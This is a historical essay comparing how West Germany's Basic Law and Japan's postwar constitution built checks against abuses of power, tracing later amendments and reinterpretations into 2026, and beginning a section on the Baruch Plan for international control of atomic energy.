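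The Parliamentary Council opened in Bonn on 1 September. The state parliaments had chosen its 65 voting members. The Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) and the Social Democrats had 27 seats each, the liberal Free Democrats had five and three small parties had two each. *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution* (Birke, 1995) cites a British Foreign Office assessment from that autumn that the two large parties avoided close votes because these would give the small parties the casting vote, and that no Basic Law could last long if either large party opposed its main provisions.

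This was close to a real veil of ignorance, because neither large party could know which of them would govern, so each had reason to protect whoever lost. In the first election, in August 1949, the Christian Democrats won 31% of the vote and the Social Democrats 29%. The Christian Democrat Konrad Adenauer, who had presided over the Council, became chancellor with exactly the 202 votes he needed. On some questions, though, the parties could foresee their interests. The Social Democrats wanted a strong central government to carry out their economic programme, while the Christian Democrats, and above all the Bavarians, wanted strong states.

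The occupiers intervened on the same question. Their liaison officers followed the committees and lobbied members at dinners and cocktail parties. On 22 November 1948 the governors sent a memorandum asking for stronger states and tighter limits on federal taxation. The Council's main committee treated it as commentary and carried on. The dispute came to a head in the spring, and the Social Democratic leaders rejected the Allied demands on 20 April. Unknown to the Christian Democrats, the three foreign ministers had already agreed to make concessions, and the two sides settled on 25 April. The British liaison officer later concluded that pressure from General Lucius Clay, the American governor, had produced a less federal constitution than the Council would otherwise have written. Birke worked only from British files, which may exaggerate the British role, but the quarrels he describes were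 overwhelmingly about money and the states. The provisions that drew on Weimar's failure came from the Germans, and the Allies raised few objections to those provisions.

The Council had planned to finish in eight to ten weeks but took more than eight months. It adopted the Basic Law on 8 May 1949 by 53 votes to 12. Six of the eight CSU members voted against, as did both members of each small party, including the Communists. Four days later the governors approved the text with reservations, and their letter of approval barred the new government from using its emergency police powers without Allied consent (German History in Documents and Images, *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer*, 1949). Every state parliament except Bavaria's ratified the Basic Law, and Bavaria's still accepted it as valid, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Frankfurt Documents*. The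 Basic Law came into force on 23 May.

Few West Germans had followed any of this. *„…in einen Nebel der Anonymität gehüllt…“* (Reimer, 2024) quotes a participant who complained in 1949 that a fog of anonymity had surrounded the Council from its first day. Ackerman expects founders to draw their authority from a mobilised public. The Basic Law lacked such support, so its later authority must have come from somewhere else.

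### The devices and the abuses they answered

The Herrenchiemsee draft opened by stating that the state exists for the sake of people, not people for the sake of the state. The Council cut that line but kept the idea in Article 1, which makes human dignity inviolable. The article's third paragraph binds lawmakers, officials and judges to the basic rights as directly enforceable law. Under the Weimar constitution, lawyers had often read such rights as guidance that parliament could ignore.

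Article 79 allows amendments by two thirds of both the Bundestag, the elected lower house, and the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit. Its third paragraph, the eternity clause, forbids amendments affecting the division of the country into states, their part in making federal law, or the principles set out in Articles 1 and 20, which include democracy and the rule of law. The clause was a response to the vote of March 1933. It could not stop an armed party from seizing power, but it would prevent the party from giving the seizure a legal form, as Hitler did. Judges, officers and civil servants would then have to choose openly between the constitution and the new rulers.

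The clause covers less than its nickname suggests. *Synopse*, a table comparing the Herrenchiemsee draft with the final text, shows that the experts had wanted to forbid any motion to abolish basic rights. The final version protects only principles, so free speech and the secrecy of the post have absolute protection only as far as dignity or democracy requires it. Article 79 is not on its own list of protected provisions, so lawyers also dispute whether a two-thirds majority could delete the clause first and then amend what it had protected. The clause also looked odd in a provisional document, since Article 146 provided from the start that the Basic Law would lapse once the German people freely adopted a constitution.

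The constructive vote of no confidence, in Article 67, was a response to the Nazi and Communist majority of 1932. The Bundestag can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote. It has tried this twice. In 1972 the opposition fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt, and in 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. In *The Basic Law*, Donald Kommers (2019) gives this rule and the fixed four-year term part of the credit for stable governments. The rule would have helped Weimar less, because no candidate had a majority in 1932, and Article 67 only keeps in office a chancellor who may be unable to pass any laws. The more important change was to the presidency. A convention of federal and state delegates elects the president, who has no power to rule by decree, so party leaders can no longer leave the president to govern while they refuse to compromise.

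Article 21 allows the banning of parties that set out to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. Weimar had tolerated such a party, the Nazis, who banned all the others once in government. The drafters therefore gave the decision to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Herrenchiemsee draft explicitly barred any authority from acting against a party as unconstitutional without the court's ruling. The court has banned two parties, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it found the aims of the National Democratic Party unconstitutional but refused to ban it, because it had no realistic chance of achieving them. A party can therefore be too weak to ban, and by the time it is strong enough, millions of voters may see the ban as an attack on them.

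The drafters gave that court more power than its Weimar predecessor. In July 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, had used an emergency decree to depose the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest state. The constitutional court of the day ruled partly in Prussia's favour but left Papen's commissioners in control. The Federal Constitutional Court, which opened in 1951, can strike down federal and state laws and settle disputes between the organs of government. The law that set it up also lets anyone complain to it that the state has violated their basic rights, and the Bundestag and Bundesrat added that right to the Basic Law in 1969.

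Adenauer tested the court's authority in 1960, when he set up a television company under federal control. The next year the court ruled that broadcasting belonged to the states. Adenauer told the Bundestag that his cabinet thought the judgment was wrong, but he gave up the company. Kommers calls officials' record of compliance with the court extraordinary, even in highly controversial cases.

### An army under parliamentary control

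West Germany had no armed forces in 1949, and the occupation statute reserved control of disarmament to the Allies. The Basic Law still set two limits on a future army. It outlawed preparations for a war of aggression, and Article 4 gave everyone the right to refuse armed service on grounds of conscience. The Parliamentary Council added the right of refusal, which was not in the Herrenchiemsee draft, to protect conscripts before anyone had proposed raising an army.

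The Korean War changed Western policy within a year. In 1952 Adenauer's government signed a treaty to join a European Defence Community with a common army. The Social Democrats argued that the Basic Law gave no authority to raise troops, while the government claimed that a ban on aggressive war implied a right of defence. The opposition, the government and the federal president all took the question to the Constitutional Court. Before it could rule, the 1953 election gave Adenauer's coalition a two-thirds majority, which it used in 1954 to amend the Basic Law to authorise defence and a draft. As Kommers emphasises, all sides accepted the court's right to decide, but the government never had to show what it would do if it lost.

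France's parliament rejected the Defence Community in August 1954, and West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, when the occupation formally ended. The first 101 volunteers received their appointments that November. Further amendments to the Basic Law came into force on 19 March 1956, when the forces had only a few thousand of a planned half a million soldiers. The Social Democrats had opposed rearmament but voted for the amendments, because the army would be created anyway and they wanted parliament to control it.

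The amendments dealt with faults of the Weimar army. The president had been its supreme commander, its generals had kept it largely out of parliament's reach, and in 1920 its leaders had refused to fire on troops who were trying to overthrow the government. The new text gave command in peacetime to the defence minister, who answers to the Bundestag, and in wartime to the chancellor. The size and basic organisation of the forces had to appear in the budget. The Bundestag's defence committee gained the powers of a committee of inquiry, and a quarter of its members could require it to investigate, so a governing majority could not block an investigation of its own minister. Any use of the army inside the country would require another constitutional amendment. Article 1, which in 1949 had bound "the administration" to respect basic rights, now bound "the executive power", which made clear that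 soldiers were included.

The amendments also created the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces. Ernst Paul, a Social Democrat who had spent the Nazi years in Sweden, suggested the idea, based on a similar Swedish office. Any soldier may write to the Commissioner without going through a superior. The Commissioner can demand files, inspect any unit unannounced and report to the Bundestag, but cannot give orders or punish anyone. The office therefore acts as a check only by informing the Bundestag, which can cut the budget or bring down the government.

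The Bundestag passed the law on the Commissioner's duties in 1957, but the first Commissioner did not start work until 1959, when the forces had grown to well over 100,000. In 1964 his successor, Hellmuth Heye, warned in a magazine that the army was at risk of becoming a state within the state. The outcry in the Bundestag and the government was mostly against Heye, and he resigned.

The most serious early test came in October 1962, when police occupied the offices of the news magazine Der Spiegel and arrested its publisher and several editors over an article on the army's poor readiness for war. The defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, had helped to arrange an arrest in Spain and then denied his involvement to the Bundestag. He lost his post because of public anger and because the Free Democrats, a coalition partner with its own interests, pulled their ministers out of the government. He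 had already gone when the Constitutional Court ruled on the magazine's complaint, which failed because the judges split four to four.

Parliamentary control grew in 1994, when the Constitutional Court drew on the 1956 amendments to rule that the government needs the Bundestag's consent before it sends armed forces into action abroad. The Bundestag has almost always consented, but ministers now have to ask for a limited mandate and defend its renewal. The 1956 checks had an unusual advantage over the other early checks because the people who wrote them were creating the army at the same time, so no established officer corps was in a position to bargain.

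### Emergency powers in 1968

Weimar's Article 48 had done so much harm that the Parliamentary Council left most emergency powers out of the Basic Law. The Herrenchiemsee draft had provided for an emergency law that could limit basic rights, but the final text kept little more than a clause on police. Under the treaties that ended the occupation, the three Allies therefore kept the right to protect their troops in an emergency until West German law provided for their protection.

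Successive governments drafted emergency amendments from around 1960, but none could win the necessary two-thirds majority in the Bundestag. All the parties there accepted the idea in principle but disagreed over terms. The trade unions opposed any such amendment, fearing that a government would use emergency powers against strikes. In late 1966 the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats formed a grand coalition with far more than two thirds of the seats, and on 30 May 1968, after mass demonstrations, the Bundestag passed the amendments by 384 votes to 100.

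The emergency laws of 1968 added sixteen articles to the Basic Law. Only the Bundestag can declare a "state of defence", by two thirds of the votes cast and with the consent of the Bundesrat. If it cannot meet, a committee drawn from both chambers acts in its place, but the committee may not amend the Basic Law, and its laws lapse within six months of the end of the emergency. The Bundestag and Bundesrat can end the emergency at any time. Nothing may impair the Constitutional Court's functions while it lasts. Under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, the president had both declared the emergency and ruled by decree during it. Under the 1968 rules, the government gains emergency powers only if other bodies declare the emergency.

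No government has ever declared a state of defence, so the rules' survival for more than half a century shows little about their strength. One of the amendments, however, took effect at once. It allowed the authorities to intercept post and telephone calls without ever telling the people concerned, and to replace review by the courts with review by a body that parliament appointed. In 1970 the Constitutional Court upheld this by five votes to three, and the dissenting judges held that it breached the eternity clause. This was the first serious test of the most heavily entrenched part of the Basic Law, and its meaning depended on how a majority of the judges read it.

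The Basic Law is easy to amend by American standards. Kommers counts 46 amending acts by 1999, when the United States had amended its constitution 17 times since 1791. He notes that the three great rounds of change, in 1954 to 1956, 1968 to 1969 and 1990 to 1994, came when two-thirds majorities in both chambers were easy to assemble. There were therefore several chances to add new checks after 1949, and each depended on party strength.

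### Prosperity and occupation

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that the Basic Law's text mattered little. Weimar Germany had six million registered unemployed in early 1932. West Germany's economy grew by about 8% a year in the 1950s, and in the early 1960s it had more job vacancies than unemployed workers. Few people had reason to overthrow the system, and hundreds of thousands of Allied soldiers were ready to intervene if anyone tried.

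British officials raised a version of this doubt before the Basic Law existed. Birke quotes the liaison officer in Bonn, who thought the question was whether West German society had enough "cohesion, vitality and stability" to resist totalitarian temptations. Another official wrote in December 1948 that rights and institutional safeguards, however perfect, could not by themselves prevent a relapse.

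The occupation explains much of this outcome. The Allies licensed political parties until 1950, so no successor to the Nazi party took part in writing the Basic Law. *Cornerstone of Democracy* calls it implausible that the victors would have given the Germans complete freedom, and notes that party leaders shielded one another from charges of collaboration. The army was under foreign restraint as well as parliamentary control, because West Germany had assigned its combat forces to NATO command and promised not to manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The foreign restraints, and not only the 1956 amendments, may therefore have kept the generals loyal.

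East Germany provides a rough comparison. It adopted a constitution in October 1949 under Soviet occupation, in a society with the same history. That text guaranteed free speech, a free press, the right to strike and even the right to emigrate. Its Article 6 made "incitement to boycott" democratic institutions a crime, a provision with some likeness to the West's rules against the enemies of democracy. East German courts, which the ruling party controlled, used it to imprison opponents of the regime. Occupation alone therefore does not produce a working constitution, and neither does a good list of rights. The occupiers differed, and so did the independence of the people who applied the text. (The American occupation of Japan, which left a far deeper mark on the drafting, is a further comparison.)

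The effect of prosperity is harder to test, because there is no West Germany without it to compare. Kommers admits that nobody has an exact measure of the Basic Law's influence, but he thinks it foolhardy to deny that influence. The television case is better evidence of it than the country's general stability. Economic growth may have made Adenauer's defeat easier to bear, but it can't explain why the states could take him to court or why he had to accept the ruling. Unemployment had passed five million by early 2005, and no party that rejected the constitution came near power. This too is only partial evidence, because welfare payments were much better than in 1932.

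### The court after 2024

The objection has had a harder test in recent years, with the occupation long over and the economy stagnant. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) had become one of the country's largest parties, and politicians had watched governments in Hungary and Poland take control of their constitutional courts. The Polish government did much of this by ordinary law. Most of the rules protecting the German court's independence were also ordinary law, so a simple majority in the Bundestag could have added judges and filled the new seats.

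On 19 December 2024 the Bundestag voted by 600 to 69, with the AfD opposed, to move the core rules on the Federal Constitutional Court into the Basic Law, and the Bundesrat agreed the next day. The amendment fixes the number of judges at sixteen in two chambers, limits each to a single term of twelve years with retirement at 68, and confirms that the court's decisions bind all other state bodies. It also lets ordinary law provide that if one house fails to elect a judge in time, the other may do so. The amendment's sponsors could see who might gain power, so they were not acting behind a veil of ignorance. They used a majority they expected to lose to protect the court, a motive that scholars call insurance.

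They had little time left. The coalition government had already collapsed, and voters elected a new Bundestag on 23 February 2025. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together won 413 of its 630 seats, seven short of two thirds. The Free Democrats, the fourth sponsor of the amendment, won none. The AfD won 152 seats, too few to block an amendment alone, but it and the Left, which won 64, together hold more than a third. The two have no alliance, and the Left, a socialist party, opposes the AfD on almost everything. An amendment now needs votes from at least one of them, and the Christian Democrats have a standing party resolution against cooperating with either.

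The old Bundestag kept its powers until the new one met on 25 March 2025, and its leaders used the remaining time to amend the Basic Law. On 18 March it voted by 512 to 206 to loosen the constitutional limit on government debt, chiefly for defence. The AfD and the Left had asked the Constitutional Court to stop the session, but the court refused. Legislationline's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* lists the resulting act, dated 22 March 2025, as the latest amendment in its English text.

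The 2024 amendment did not entrench the important rule that the Bundestag elects its half of the judges by a two-thirds majority, which forces the parties to agree on candidates. That rule remains in an ordinary statute that a simple majority could repeal. Entrenching it would also have entrenched the power of any hostile third to block appointments. In July 2025 the Bundestag called off a vote on three judges because members of the governing Christian Democrats refused to support Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, the candidate of their Social Democratic partners. The AfD was not the direct cause. Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew in August, and on 25 September the Bundestag elected a replacement and the other two candidates, each by the required two thirds.

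## The Japanese constitution, 1946 to 1947

The American occupiers of Japan wrote the draft constitution themselves, unlike the Allies in West Germany. They took little more than a week, and the Japanese cabinet agreed to follow the draft nine days after its ministers first saw it.

The generals whose return the Allies feared had drawn much of their power from the constitution of 1889. Under that constitution, the emperor was sovereign and commanded the armed forces, and the chiefs of staff reported to him rather than to the cabinet. From 1936 only serving officers could be army or navy minister, so either service could bring down a government by withdrawing its minister and refusing to supply another. The army did this in July 1940, and the next cabinet signed an alliance with Germany and Italy two months later.

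After Japan surrendered in August 1945, General Douglas MacArthur ran the occupation as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers and gave his orders through the Japanese government. In October the cabinet set up a committee on constitutional revision, led by Joji Matsumoto, a cabinet minister and commercial lawyer.

### The Far Eastern Commission's deadline

In December 1945 the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers agreed to create an eleven-country Far Eastern Commission to make policy for occupied Japan. According to the National Diet Library's *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC* (1945), the cable that told MacArthur of the agreement, the commission could act by majority only if the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China all concurred. Washington could not send MacArthur a directive on "fundamental changes in the Japanese constitutional structure" until the commission had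 agreed. The commission was due to start work on 26 February 1946.

Brigadier General Courtney Whitney, head of the Government Section of MacArthur's headquarters, argued on 1 February in a *Memorandum for the Supreme Commander* (1946) that MacArthur still had "unrestricted authority" over the constitution, except that he would have to consult the American Joint Chiefs of Staff before removing the emperor. Once the commission had issued a policy, any member of the Allied Council, an advisory body in Tokyo with a Soviet member, could object to MacArthur's orders on the subject, and MacArthur's decision would no longer be final. Whitney added that an "order" meant compulsion, so if the Japanese government submitted a reform and MacArthur merely approved it, the Council could not hold it up, though the commission could still review his approval. This gave the Americans a legal reason, as well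 as a political one, to have the Japanese government present the draft as its own.

That same day the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun published a draft from Matsumoto's committee and criticised it as too conservative because it kept the emperor's right to rule. On 2 February Whitney advised MacArthur not to wait for the official version. He expected it to be unacceptable and thought it better to "orient them" beforehand with an American draft, the National Diet Library records. Four days later, in a *Check sheet, Government Section to Commander-in-Chief* (1946), he reported that the cabinet's plan kept an army and a navy. Ministers had disagreed about this because some thought that mentioning armed forces in the constitution would arouse suspicion.

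### The February draft

MacArthur gave Whitney his instructions on 3 February. The *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander to be "musts"* kept the emperor at the head of the state but made his powers depend on the constitution and the will of the people. They also ended the privileges of the nobility. Japan was to renounce war, "even for preserving its own security", and never have an army, navy or air force.

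The Government Section began drafting the next day. *Six Days to Reinvent Japan* (Gibney, 1996) describes the drafters as a group of young Americans. Charles Kades, the lawyer who led the work, dropped the phrase about Japan's own security because he thought it unrealistic to deny a country the right to defend itself. MacArthur approved the finished text on 12 February.

On 13 February Whitney took it to the official residence of Shigeru Yoshida, the foreign minister, where Yoshida and Matsumoto expected to discuss Matsumoto's proposals. According to *Record of Events on 13 February 1946* (1946), an account by three of Whitney's officers, Whitney called the Japanese draft "wholly unacceptable", handed over copies of the American one and went into the garden while the ministers read. He told a Japanese aide who came out to him, "We are out here enjoying the warmth of atomic energy".

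Whitney then told the Japanese officials that MacArthur had protected the emperor against demands for a war crimes investigation but was "not omnipotent". He said adopting the new text would make the emperor "practically unassailable". MacArthur did not require the cabinet to sponsor the text, but if it refused, he would put the principles to the people himself. Whitney called acceptance the conservatives' "only hope of survival".

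Matsumoto asked why the draft gave the Diet, Japan's parliament, only one chamber. He argued that a second chamber would keep policy steady when one party replaced another. Whitney answered that MacArthur would consider such points so long as the basic principles survived, and the Japanese eventually got their second chamber.

The cabinet agreed on 22 February to follow the American draft, and the Far Eastern Commission started work four days later. The National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government* gives the later dates. Japanese officials finished their version on 2 March, and Matsumoto and Tatsuo Sato, an official of the Bureau of Legislation, delivered it on the morning of 4 March. Sato and the Government Section's staff then worked through the night and into the next afternoon to settle a final text. On 6 March the cabinet published an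 outline as its own work, with a statement of support from MacArthur.

The outline surprised Washington and angered the commission, whose members could see that MacArthur's headquarters had shaped it. They asked him to postpone the general election of 10 April, to give voters time to consider the text, and to send an officer to discuss it with them. He refused both requests. The commission could review the outline but could change nothing without US agreement, so the voting rule that might have blocked MacArthur in March now helped to protect what he had done.

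Everyone knew that MacArthur held the power, so there was no veil of ignorance. There was little time to make a deal because other governments were about to gain a say through the Far Eastern Commission. The conservatives wanted to keep the emperor, whom Australia wanted to put on trial, and MacArthur wanted the emperor's help in running a quiet occupation. A deal that kept the emperor in return for his help was easier to make before the commission began its work.

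### Sovereignty, war and amendment

Article 1 makes the emperor "the symbol of the State" and places sovereign power with the people. The Diet chooses the prime minister, and the cabinet answers to the Diet. Article 81 lets the Supreme Court strike down any law or official act that conflicts with the constitution, a power that no Japanese court had held before.

In Article 9 the Japanese people renounce war and the threat or use of force to settle international disputes. Its second paragraph adds that Japan will never maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". This ban went much further than the West German ban on preparing a war of aggression. A Japanese government that wanted an army would have to amend the article or reinterpret it.

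The constitution is hard to amend. Two thirds of all the members of each house must propose an amendment, and a majority of those voting in a referendum must then approve it (Jones, *Amendments (Article 96)*). An absent member therefore counts as a vote against.

MacArthur insisted on "complete legal continuity" with the constitution of 1889, which only the emperor could propose to amend. In June 1946 Emperor Hirohito therefore submitted the new constitution, which ended his sovereignty, to the Diet as an amendment. Unlike the founders Ackerman describes, who broke the existing rules, MacArthur followed them in form, but the authority for the change came from a foreign army.

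### What the Diet changed

The election on 10 April was the first in which Japanese women could vote for the Diet. Yoshida became prime minister in May. The Privy Council, the emperor's advisory body, approved the draft with one dissenter, Tatsukichi Minobe. Nationalists had driven Minobe, a legal scholar, from public life in 1935 for teaching that the emperor was an organ of the state.

The National Diet Library's *Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* traces the bill from there. A committee of the House of Representatives under Hitoshi Ashida took it up on 1 July, and a subcommittee revised it in closed sessions from 25 July to 20 August. The House passed it on 24 August by 421 votes to 8. The upper house, the House of Peers, approved an amended version on 6 October, and the lower house accepted that version the next day with five votes against. The emperor promulgated the constitution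 on 3 November 1946, and it took effect on 3 May 1947.

The representatives stated the people's sovereignty more plainly, added a right to a minimum standard of living, required most ministers to be members of the Diet and transferred the imperial household's property to the nation. They also added the opening words of Article 9's second paragraph, "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph". These words, known as the Ashida amendment, allow a second reading of the ban on armed forces. If the aim is to renounce war as a means of settling disputes, Japan might be allowed to keep forces for other purposes, such as self-defence.

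In July the Far Eastern Commission had asked that all ministers be civilians, but MacArthur's headquarters had let Yoshida's government omit the rule because a country without a military had no soldiers to exclude. On 21 September the Chinese delegation warned that Japan might now form a military under "pretexts such as self-defense", according to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries*. The commission renewed its demand, and the House of Peers wrote the rule into Article 66. Japanese had no suitable word for "civilian", so a subcommittee invented one, *bunmin*. The men who wrote the rule thus foresaw in 1946 that the ban on armed forces might fail, and they prepared a weaker check in case it did.

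Yoshida had taken a different view in June, when he told the Diet that Article 9 gave up even defensive war, because most modern wars had been fought in the name of self-defence. The Communist Sanzo Nosaka objected that defensive wars were just, and his party voted against the constitution.

### The dispute over imposition

Japanese conservatives have long called this an imposed constitution. Foreign officers wrote the draft in English, and the cabinet accepted it while a general who could dismiss its members spoke of their political survival. Matsumoto later recalled a more explicit threat to the emperor than the American record contains. Whitney's officers wrote that record, so it probably doesn't exaggerate the pressure. The occupation's censors also forbade the press to mention the role of MacArthur's headquarters in the drafting.

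The charge that the constitution was imposed is weaker for the finished text than for the February draft. Whitney had left the details open, which allowed the Japanese to obtain a second chamber and several new articles. The origin of Article 9 is disputed. MacArthur later credited the idea to Kijuro Shidehara, the prime minister in early 1946. *Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?* adds another possible source, a letter by Toshio Shiratori, a former diplomat. Yoshida passed the letter to Shidehara, and it had reached MacArthur's headquarters by 20 January, though nobody knows who there read it.

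The occupiers also offered a chance to reconsider. On 17 October 1946 the Far Eastern Commission decided that it and the Diet should review the constitution between one and two years after it took effect. MacArthur told Yoshida of the decision in January 1947, and Yoshida replied that he had "carefully noted the contents", according to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 5 Enactment of the Constitution of Japan*. The commission announced the decision only in March 1948, just after Ashida became prime minister. His government proposed no amendment, and neither did Yoshida's after he returned to office that October.

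Neither this nor the vote of 421 to 8 shows much about what a free Diet would have done, because the Americans were still in charge. In a private letter, summarised by the National Diet Library, Yoshida wrote that the text was imperfect but that it was better to settle the matter in the circumstances. A fairer test came after the occupation ended in 1952. Conservatives formed the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) in 1955, and it has governed for most of the time since. It made revision one of its aims, but opponents, including Socialists who had come to treat Article 9 as their own cause, held more than a third of the Diet and blocked it. This shows that the constitution had committed defenders, although Article 96 would have let them block revision even if most of the country had wanted it.

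### Why the text has never changed

No government has ever amended the constitution. Law's *Three Popular Misconceptions about Japanese Constitution* treats the obvious explanation, that Article 96 makes the text too hard to amend, as a misconception that the LDP has spread. The article's threshold resembles those in other countries that amend their constitutions regularly. However, the Diet did not pass a law on how to hold the required referendum until 2007, sixty years after the constitution took effect. In 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe tried to lower the requirement in the Diet to a simple majority, but he dropped the plan when even some supporters of revision objected.

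Kenneth Mori McElwain, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo, offers a different explanation, which he developed with Christian Winkler in *What's Unique about Japan's Constitution?* (2015). The constitution is short, at 4,988 words against an average of about 21,000 for constitutions worldwide, according to an essay of his summarised in FPCJ's *The Unique Framework of Japan's Constitution, 70 Years Since Enactment*. The text leaves much of the detail of government to ordinary law, so the Diet seldom needs an amendment to reorganise the state. In 1994, for example, the Diet replaced the voting system for the lower house by statute, which would have required an amendment in countries whose constitutions fix the voting system. In *The Anomalous Life of the Japanese Constitution*, McElwain asked whether Abe needed to amend the text at all to achieve his policy goals.

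This accounts well for the contrast with West Germany, whose Basic Law sets out the division of taxes and powers between the federation and the states in detail and needed dozens of amendments. It accounts less well for the United States, whose original constitution was shorter still and gained ten amendments within four years. It explains least about Article 9, the article that matters most here. Article 9 does not leave the existence of an army to ordinary law, so brevity cannot be why governments that wanted to change it from the 1950s onwards failed to do so.

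*Constitutional stability in Japan not due to popular approval* (Yokodaido, 2019) argues that the constitution has not been amended because political, structural and cultural causes have gradually deprived it of its force, so politicians have no need to change it. The history of Article 9 partly supports this argument.

### Article 9 after 1950

The Americans were the first to turn against the limit they had sponsored. When the Korean War began in June 1950, MacArthur sent his occupation troops to Korea and told Yoshida's government to recruit a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. In 1953 Vice President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo that the United States had made a mistake in disarming Japan. By then the Americans could no longer remove the limit from Japan's constitution.

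Successive governments reinterpreted them instead.

| Date | What the government did | How it read Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Kept no forces | The article gives up even defensive war |
| 1950 | Raised the National Police Reserve | A police force is not an army |
| 1952 | Enlarged it into the National Safety Force | "War potential" means the capacity to fight a modern war |
| 1954 | Created the Self-Defense Forces | Japan may keep the minimum force it needs to defend itself |
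| 1972 | Ruled out fighting to defend an ally | Collective self-defence exceeds that minimum |
| 2014–2015 | Allowed limited collective self-defence | Japan may help a close partner under attack if its own survival is at stake |

Japan's Ministry of Defense sets out the official view of Article 9 and the right of self-defence in *Fundamental Concepts of National Defense* (2014). Japanese governments argue that every sovereign state has a right to defend itself, and that forces no larger than self-defence requires do not amount to war potential. On this reading, the limit depends on what the government of the day thinks self-defence requires. Governments have not relied on the Ashida amendment to make this argument.

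Courts did little to enforce the article. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that it does not take away Japan's right to defend itself. The court also held that judges should not review a highly political treaty, such as the one that allowed American bases, unless it is clearly unconstitutional. A district court in Sapporo ruled in 1973 that the Self-Defense Forces were unconstitutional, but a higher court overturned the ruling. In 1982 the Supreme Court ended the case without deciding whether the forces were constitutional.

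Most of the restraint came from the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, a small office of government lawyers that vets bills and advises ministers on the constitution. For decades its officials maintained that Japan could not use force to defend another country. In 2013 Abe appointed a diplomat from outside the bureau to lead it. The bureau then changed its opinion, and on 1 July 2014 the cabinet adopted the new reading. In September 2015 the Diet passed laws to implement it, although three constitutional scholars, including one chosen as a witness by the LDP, had told a lower-house commission that the bills were unconstitutional. A writer on I-CONnect, the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, argues that the change damaged the custom of neutral interpretation, and that governments do not need the amendment procedure if they can get the same result by reinterpretation.

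Abe thus loosened the limit through an ordinary appointment, without the two-thirds vote in the Diet that Article 96 requires for an amendment. He could do so because the bureau's independence rested on custom.

Still, the article has restrained governments. In 1951 Yoshida cited it, along with the country's poverty, when American negotiators pressed him for a large army. South Korea, also an American ally, sent a total of about 300,000 soldiers to the Vietnam War, while Japan sent none. The Self-Defense Forces have never fought a battle, and the 2015 laws permit collective self-defence only with the minimum force and when no other means would protect Japan. American protection and public dislike of war may explain as much of this record as Article 9 does, but the article obliged ministers to justify each expansion and gave opponents a text to cite.

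### The amendment debate in late 2026

In October 2025 the LDP under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi replaced Komeito, a coalition partner cautious about revising the constitution, with the Japan Innovation Party, which favours revision. On 8 February 2026 the LDP won 316 of the 465 seats in the lower house, enough on its own to meet the two-thirds requirement there. The Japan News' *Japanese Constitutional Revision Debate Expected to be Revived* (2026) notes that the coalition still had no majority in the upper house. If the Americans' plan for a single-chamber Diet had survived Matsumoto's objection, the LDP could have sent an amendment to a referendum without other parties' votes, though the election might have gone differently under that system.

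Takaichi told her party in April that "the time has come", and that she wanted a proposal in sight by its next convention, now due in February 2027. The LDP would keep Article 9 unchanged and add an article that mentions the Self-Defense Forces, while its coalition partner would delete Article 9's second paragraph and provide for a national defence force, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). The LDP's 2012 draft constitution went further than its current position, providing for a "National Defense Military" with its own tribunals.

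*Japan's coalition opens talks on constitutional status of armed forces* (Report, 2026) says that the two coalition parties agreed in October to begin consultations on Article 9. By then the Self-Defense Forces were converting two large ships to carry fighter jets and receiving missiles with a range of up to 1,000 kilometres.

A proposed emergency clause has advanced further. The constitution contains no emergency powers, and the clause might let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law after a disaster or an armed attack, or extend legislators' terms. A lower-house commission discussed a draft outline in May, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House Panel Discusses Emergency Clause Draft Outline*, but the opposition has kept the LDP from setting up a committee to write the articles.

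The upper house's commission debated revision on 4 November, a day after the constitution's eightieth anniversary. Tsuneo Kitamura of the LDP called it "extremely abnormal" that the people had never voted on the question. *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also reports that Taku Yamazoe, the Communist Party's policy chief, replied that revision was not a priority for the public. His party voted against the constitution in 1946 but now defends it.

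Sakaiya (2026) writes in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* that voters broadly support the defence buildup but do not share the LDP's view that Article 9 needs amending. He still argues for amendment, as a way to defend constitutionalism.

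## The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1944 to 1949

The Allies could shape the German and Japanese constitutions because they had won the war. Nobody held that kind of power over the United States or the Soviet Union, the two strongest victors. The 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control therefore needed the voluntary agreement of both the Soviet government and two thirds of the American Senate.

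The United States already had atomic weapons by the time of the Baruch Plan. It tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. American officials expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb too but disagreed about when, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, usually estimated twenty.

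### Warnings before the bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr sought international control of the atomic bomb before it was finished. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiations. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security. He said nothing specific about inspection or what would happen to existing weapons. He wanted to act early because an approach before the weapon existed might build trust, while a later one could look like a threat.

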